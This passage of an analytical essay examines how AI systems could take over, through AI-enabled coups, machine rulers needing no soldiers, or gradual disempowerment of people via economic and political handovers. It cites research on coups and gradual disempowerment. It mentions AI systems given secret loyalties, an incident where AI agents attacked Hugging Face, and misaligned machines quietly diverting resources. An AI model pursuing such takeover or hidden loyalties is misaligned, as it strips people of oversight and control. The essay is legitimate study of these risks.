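The best-known objection concerns disease. A reader of the AI Impacts post argued that smallpox and other diseases had wrecked American societies and their chains of command, and that weapons and cunning mattered much less. Kokotajlo first added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew that caveat after reading three history books. He also points out that disease did not help Afonso. But Afonso wanted only ports, not whole empires, and even so he failed to take Aden in 1513.

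In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall argued that indigenous allies and Africans did much of the fighting that popular accounts credit to a few Spaniards. Participants wrote many of those accounts and had good reason to flatter themselves. In *The Aztec Empire*, an article in an undergraduate history journal, Gardiner notes that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and the native people as childlike.

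The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to destroy Tenochtitlan, and could have killed the exhausted Spaniards in 1520. They later described themselves to the Spanish king as fellow conquerors and won some privileges, such as exemption from the grants that gave individual Spaniards the labour of other communities. In their view, the Spaniards had helped them win a war against an old enemy.

This weakens the claim that a tiny force can defeat a large one by itself. Kokotajlo can accept that point, though, because he already gives diplomacy much of the credit, and a machine that found allies would not need to fight alone. The Tlaxcalans also show how badly allies can misjudge a newcomer, since they knew Tenochtitlan well but could not foresee how many more Spaniards would come.

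Unlike the people Cortés conquered, people today can read about how he did it. Kokotajlo suggests that Japan escaped conquest in the nineteenth century because it was not behind the Western powers in diplomatic and strategic skill, although its weapons were far worse. Japanese leaders had also seen China's defeat in the Opium War. No machine has taken over a country, so people would have to learn from fiction, forecasts and smaller incidents such as the one at Hugging Face.

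### Rulers who need no soldiers

In all of these cases, the ruler or conqueror needed people to fight. Automation could remove that need. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a study of *AI-enabled coups*, in which a small group of people uses AI to seize power. They describe three ways in which advanced AI could make this easier:

1. A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
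2. The builders of an AI system could give it a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every safety test and then take part in a coup.
3. A few people could keep the best AI systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, of the British research group Forethought, begins with how coups work without AI. Plotters have to persuade enough soldiers and officials to join them, or at least to stand aside. The elite unit in Moscow could refuse to attack in 1991 because its members had consciences, families and doubts about who would win, whereas an army of drones that followed every order would have attacked.

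Humans would lead these coups, but a machine ruler could do without human soldiers in much the same way. Machines might be able to substitute for each of Sharp's sources of power.

| Source of power | What a human ruler needs | What a machine ruler could use |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | People who accept the ruler's right to command | Control of the machines that carry out commands |
| Cooperation | Officials and workers | AI agents and robots |
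| Skills and knowledge | Engineers, doctors, administrators | Software |
| Habits and beliefs | Loyalty, fear, a shared cause | Training that makes machines obey |
| Material resources | Taxpayers and suppliers | Automated mines, farms and factories |
| Sanctions | Police officers and soldiers | Surveillance software and armed drones |

If a ruler had everything in the last column, withdrawing obedience would achieve nothing. Sharp's own theory implies this, because he says that people's leverage depends on how much the ruler needs them.

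A group that the ruler does not need can sometimes get help from a group that the ruler does need. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung called this a "great chain of nonviolence". American voters could help black South Africans, for example, because South Africa's economy depended on foreign trade and loans. This would not work against a fully automated ruler, because it would not need any group of humans.

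Machines could refuse orders too, if their makers designed them to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and buying the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures would make machines somewhat unreliable tools for dictators, as soldiers have been. They would be less dependable if the machines themselves were behind the takeover, since misaligned machines might ignore the rules. One of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but its refusal did not stop the others.

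A human coup could also turn into a robot takeover. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a person who tried to seize power this way would have to trust the AI systems and could not easily use other people to control them. If the systems were misaligned, they could take power themselves, and the new dictator would already have removed the soldiers and officials who might have stopped them.

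### Rulers who have no use for the population

Guerrilla warfare depends on some restraint by the stronger side. Guerrillas leave their farms and families within the enemy's reach, so they lose if the enemy is willing to destroy both. Arreguín-Toft accepts that barbarism can defeat guerrillas, citing Russia's war against the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus between 1830 and 1859. Russian troops could not catch fighters who vanished into the forests of Chechnya, so they cut the forests down. In the South African War of 1899 to 1902, Boer commanders chose guerrilla warfare partly because they expected the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps.

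Most conquerors want something from the people they conquer, which limits how many they are willing to kill. In October 1802 the French commander in Saint-Domingue, Charles Leclerc, wrote to Napoleon that he would have to kill everyone over the age of twelve in the mountains and half of those in the plains. But France wanted the colony for its sugar and coffee, and such a massacre would have killed the people who grew them. France would have had to buy new captives from Africa in the middle of a war it was losing. A machine with robots to do the work would not lose its workforce by killing people.

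A machine might not have Mack's problem either. A government fighting a distant war loses soldiers and has to answer to voters or rival politicians. A machine could lose ten thousand drones without anyone mourning them. It would also have much more at stake than the United States had in Vietnam if defeat meant being switched off.

Guerrillas also need somewhere to hide. Swamps, forests and friendly neighbouring countries have hidden them well, but drones with heat-sensing cameras make swamps and forests less safe, and a worldwide takeover would leave no friendly country across the border. The winners in Saint-Domingue had help from the British navy at the end, but people fighting machines that controlled every country could hope for outside help only from other machines.

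At 20 guards per 1,000 inhabitants, ruling the world's 8.2 billion people by force would still take 164 million guards, more than thirty times the number of industrial robots now in factories. Software that watched everyone might considerably reduce the number of guards needed.

A machine might also follow Afonso and hold only the places it needed. If these were 1,000 data centres, power stations and chip factories, with 1,000 guards at each, it would need a million guards. It could leave people elsewhere alone as long as they kept away. People could still cut the cables and power lines between these places, as guerrillas have attacked railways. But a machine that did not care how many people died could respond very harshly.

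### How long the old leverage would last

Sceptics reply that no ruler has machines like these yet. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty and China about 2 million, and both countries depend on human workers for food, fuel and repairs. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported attacking Russian positions near Kharkiv with only drones and ground robots, but people steered them. A machine that tried to rule today would need millions of people to cooperate, and they could refuse, as Berliners refused Kapp.

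This reply is strong for now, but it becomes weaker as each kind of work is automated. If a ruler automated its army before its economy, workers could still strike, but soldiers could no longer refuse to punish them. If the economy came first, the ruler could ignore a strike but would still depend on its soldiers. People would keep some leverage in either case, but they would lose nearly all of it once both were automated. A movement that took years to organise might then be too late.

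The historical record cannot show how well people would resist after that, because every war and campaign in it was between humans. Soldiers on both sides needed food and sleep, each side could make a reasonable guess about what the other wanted, and no general could copy himself. The datasets also contain only open conflicts, so they leave out rulers so secure that nobody dared to rebel, and conquests with too little fighting to count as wars.

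Some of these differences favour humans. A human army can fight on for weeks after an enemy bombs its power stations, but few data centres could keep running that long after such an attack.

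## How control could pass to machines without a fight

Strikes, revolts and off switches protect people only if people want to use them. People might never want to if machines gained control through a long series of handovers, each of which saved somebody money or trouble. Most of the barriers would not apply in this case, because a machine needs no desire for power, no property and no army to take over a job that people give it.

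### Reliance, co-evolution and the final say

Whitby and Oliver describe two handovers of this kind: cultural reliance, in which people give up control for the sake of comfort, and co-evolution, in which control passes as both people and machines change. They gave little argument about either, mainly for lack of space, but thought that people who could avoid tyranny could very probably avoid these too.

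Failsafes and human approval may not keep people in control. A failsafe stops a machine when it does something wrong, so it doesn't prevent people from coming to rely on a machine that works well. Human approval can become a formality as that reliance grows. If a bank officer must approve every loan that a program recommends, and she gets 20 applications a day, she can spend 24 minutes on each. When the program does well, the bank gives her 400 a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. She still has the final say, but with so little time she will approve almost everything.

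The bank had good reasons for its decision, and thousands of other firms could make the same one for reasons just as good. Whitby and Oliver thought a takeover would require clearly mistaken choices, but this was not one of them.

Whitby and Oliver's *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* comes close to the problem. It warns that intelligent machines could become ubiquitous by taking over existing structures, and asks people to look closely at any government order that requires citizens to have a particular relationship with technology. Denmark has had such a rule since 2014, when it began requiring most residents to receive mail from the authorities digitally. Danes now send so few letters that the national postal company stopped delivering them at the end of 2025. Nobody seized control of the postal system, and each step saved money. But another company still delivers letters, so Danes could go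 back to paper if they had to.

Co-evolution is harder to reverse because people lose the skills they would need to manage without the machines. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain the fall. If AI did cause it, a hospital that stopped using the software would be left with doctors who were worse at finding these growths than before it was introduced.

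Neither example is a takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. On this view, people could lose control through many local handovers that were often rational. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly consider people permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so dependence alone does not qualify.

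### Why the economy, culture and the state serve people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this danger and made the fullest case for it in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because all three need people in order to function. If AI removes that need, they expect voting and buying to lose much of their influence too. They do not assume a sudden jump in what AI can do, or a machine that plans to take power.

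Companies need workers, who can refuse an order, resign or report a crime, and customers, most of whom pay with their wages. If a machine does a job for less, a company that keeps its staff may lose business to one that does not. Companies are also under pressure to automate decisions, because a manager who takes a day to approve a purchase will struggle against a rival whose program takes a second. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want, and they may end up selling mainly to one another, as in Alexander's ascended economy.

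Control could start passing to machines while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent machines. Suppose an assistant makes a news site's reporters twice as fast but pushes their stories towards whatever angers readers. If the site drives slower rivals out of business, more of the news will be written to anger readers, even though humans still sign every article.

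Culture has so far depended on people to create it and pass it on. A belief that stopped its followers from working or feeding their children tended to disappear along with them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if machines did the work, a society could adopt very harmful ideas without becoming poorer. Machines would also produce much of what people read, watch and talk to, and could exploit people's psychological weaknesses.

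### A state that lives on machines

The state also depends on people, who pay its taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. In the average developed country, about half of tax revenue comes from income tax and social security contributions, and nearly a third from taxes on spending.

Imagine a government that spends $100 billion a year and raises $80 billion of it by taxing people's wages and purchases. Over twenty years, machines take over most work, and the government comes to tax the companies that run them rather than people.

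| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from people's wages and purchases | $80 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue from companies | $20 billion | $90 billion |
| People's taxes lost in a one-month general strike | $6.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Company taxes lost if a tenth of business moves abroad | $2 billion | $9 billion |

Before the change, the finance minister worries more about a strike than about companies threatening to leave. Afterwards, the companies' departure would cost more than ten times as much as a strike. Good schools used to increase later tax revenue because educated workers earned more, but a power line to a data centre would now bring in more.

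Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain existing law. AI systems could also do much of the work of carrying out the law. Elections could still be held, but new ministers could get almost the same advice and adopt almost the same policies as the ones they replaced.

Changes in one area could also speed up the others. Companies with more money could pay for more lobbying and more persuasive media, and win laws that let them automate further.

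*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, compares such a country to states funded by oil. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments do not need their labour. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on public jobs and free health care. But Saudi Arabia does show that people can live fairly well with little control over the state, since its citizens cannot vote their rulers out.

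Norway found a large oil field in 1969 and is still a democracy. It already had strong parties, courts and unions, and it still needs its people for almost everything except the oil revenue. So a new source of revenue does not by itself determine whether a country stays democratic, though no existing country shows what would happen if machines also replaced the workers, officials and soldiers.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues in an interview with Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy spread because of competition between states. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. If machines did the producing and the fighting, that advantage would disappear.

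Pensioners complicate this argument. They do little paid work and no fighting, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. But they vote in a system that the state's workers and soldiers also rely on, and most of those workers expect to draw a pension one day. It is unclear how long the vote would protect people if the whole population did little paid work and no fighting.

### How much people had handed over by late 2026

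The share of firms that told the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, August 2026). At that rate, every firm would use AI in about 13 more years. The figure doesn't show what firms let AI decide, since a florist who asks a chatbot for a slogan counts the same as a bank that lets a program approve loans.

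Large companies have gone further. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports, from Anthropic's own measurements, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That figure doesn't measure who decided what the code should do. More code also doesn't necessarily mean many more finished products. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

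Anthropic's other measure relates more directly to control. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic rated it using its own models. The company also sells Claude, so it benefits if Claude looks capable. The figure shows that one company has let a machine take charge of many tasks, but not that the company could no longer do them itself.

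OpenAI makes a similar distinction in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It claims to have built an "automated research intern", but says that people still set its research priorities. More than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed human help, according to Help Net Security (September 2026).

AI companies seem to be handing over work to machines much faster than the average firm. This matters because they build the systems that everyone else will use.

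### Would owners and voters keep control?

The most detailed reply is *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It accepts that people might stop earning wages but denies that they would all lose economic power. If machines cannot own property, all the income they produce goes to human owners. Even if machines could earn wages, competition between copies might push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on. People could also tax machines' earnings at more than 50%.

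In the imaginary country, this is good for shareholders. It is less reassuring for a family with no shares, which needs the government to pass and keep the tax. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the government would have less reason to do so.

The essay makes a similar point about culture. Even if machines produced the films and the news, people with money would still choose what to consume. Those who became addicted to bad material would visibly do worse, and others would copy the people who did well. People do learn this way, but often slowly. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, a year after the government's first major warning, and the share took almost sixty years to fall to about 11%.

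The point about political leaders is harder to answer. A few dozen people run the governments of the United States and China and the leading AI companies. If they had truthful AI advisers, they could be warned that they were about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to agree on a way to stop it. The essay therefore treats power becoming concentrated in a small group as more likely than every human losing it. Its guess is that everyone losing power to well-aligned machines is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The essay is a set of rough notes from a couple of days' reading, and the guess is not based on a calculation.

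The same essay also tries to present the most convincing version of the danger. It imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their models. In this scenario, people who give slightly misaligned machines more freedom gain an advantage over those who don't. The first group adopts beliefs that justify this freedom, such as the idea that a machine's own projects deserve resources, and chooses AI advisers that play down the risks.

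Suppose cautious owners start with half of all wealth and earn 4% a year, while owners who let their machines do as they like earn 8%. After 40 years the cautious owners have about 18% of the total. Humans would still control the rest if the other owners' machines served them faithfully, but human control would shrink without any attack if those machines quietly spent more and more on their own projects. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how well developers can align AI systems.

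Machines in this scenario have to be misaligned enough to drift away from what people want, but not enough to seize power. According to the essay, this middle condition probably would not last, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on fixing it. Those systems might find a fix, but companies that know how to fix a product don't always do so. Social media companies have known for years how to make their feeds less addictive, but have often had good commercial reasons not to.

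Finally, a slow loss of control leaves time to respond, and the essay argues that people will understand the problem much better once it has begun. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, goes further and doubts that the process would be peaceful. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. Nineteenth-century workers broke looms and threshing machines, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He can imagine people who depend on the AI industry forming one political bloc, and people who have lost work or independence forming another if governments do too little to help them. He also doubts that Europe, China and the United States would all follow the same path, because their laws and institutions differ so much.

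This is a good objection to any forecast in which people simply watch, but the timing matters. A strike by the imaginary country's workers can do the government great harm in the fifth year, while the government may hardly notice one in the twentieth. People who are comfortable in the fifth year may see no reason to strike when it would work.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and describes a future in which people and organisations keep control while machines do more of the work. In that future, controlling AI becomes a growing part of people's jobs. Physical work offers a precedent, since engines and cranes already do far more of it than human muscles do, and people still decide what to lift.

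*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that the change will probably be slow even if AI itself improves quickly, because a new ability has to pass through four stages. Developers build a model, companies turn it into a product, users learn to work with it, and organisations and laws adapt. The last stage can take decades. American air traffic control still uses some technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are well known. Each stage gives people a chance to decide what AI may do.

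The Census figures fit this account well, but Anthropic's fit less well. Anthropic faces few of the barriers that slow other organisations, because it builds and understands the product and can change its own rules quickly. The theory would probably predict fast adoption there, but other firms may follow faster once they can buy a system that needs little adapting.

Kapoor and Narayanan also claim that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this does not look particularly hard. How hard it is depends partly on how many decisions each person must supervise. The bank officer controlled the lending decisions at 20 loans a day, but at 400 could only sign them.

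It also depends on whether a machine could persuade its supervisors. The guide predicts that AI will not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment casts some doubt on this, because AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. But giving a few pence to a children's charity is not clearly against anyone's interests.

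AI Futures Project, which also published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that within 2 to 10 years AI will start to improve itself and become capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the machine, such as the need to learn from real use. For example, a program that redesigned itself every night would still have to wait for a hospital to change its procedures.

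*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the two sides published in Asterisk in November 2025, says that no current AI system should have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. It also says that until AI can do virtually everything people can do, it will mostly be a tool and will not work independently for long periods. OpenAI's agents organised their own work for days in July 2026, which is some evidence against that prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed if AI that can do virtually everything people can do comes into use within the next decade.

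Narayanan also named an earlier warning sign. According to a commenter on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. The same discussion considers a future in which chief executives leave many decisions to AI. The commenter suggests that they might consult many narrow systems instead of one general one. The executives would still have given up their influence, but it would be spread across more machines.

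### Whether a willing handover is a takeover

After such a process, power would lie with whoever could still give orders. In the imaginary country, that might be the few thousand people who owned the companies and ran the ministries. Most people would then have lost control to other people through machines. This could happen without anyone being malevolent. The AI-enabled coups that Davidson and colleagues describe could have a similar result, but somebody has to plan a coup.

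The owners and ministers might lose control as well. If every minister who ignored the programs' advice lost office, and every director who ignored it lost business, only those who followed it would remain. The programs' decisions would then determine what happened, and no person could change the result, even if the programs had no common aim or wish to rule.

Perri 6 would not call this a takeover, because he did not count a rise to power by means that people consider legitimate. But machines have taken over if they control society and people cannot take control back, whether or not the machines wanted control. People would have agreed to each handover without ever agreeing to all of them together. Their grandchildren would have agreed to none of them and could not withdraw. Similarly, John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person cannot use their freedom to sell themselves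 into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it.

Life under such machines might be pleasant. Butler expected people to live like well-kept horses and dogs. But in the republican tradition of political philosophy, people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices without regard to their interests, even if that person is kind and never does. On this view, people would be unfree under the machines even if they were treated well, because they would depend on the machines continuing to treat them well.

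The Alignment Forum essay is more favourable to handing over decisions. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI system might decide better, so keeping control could be a grave mistake. It compares leaving humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. That may be fair, but a ten-year-old grows up and takes over from the adults. A society could keep the option of taking control back by giving machines authority for five years at a time, provided that enough people still knew how to do the work at the end of each term.
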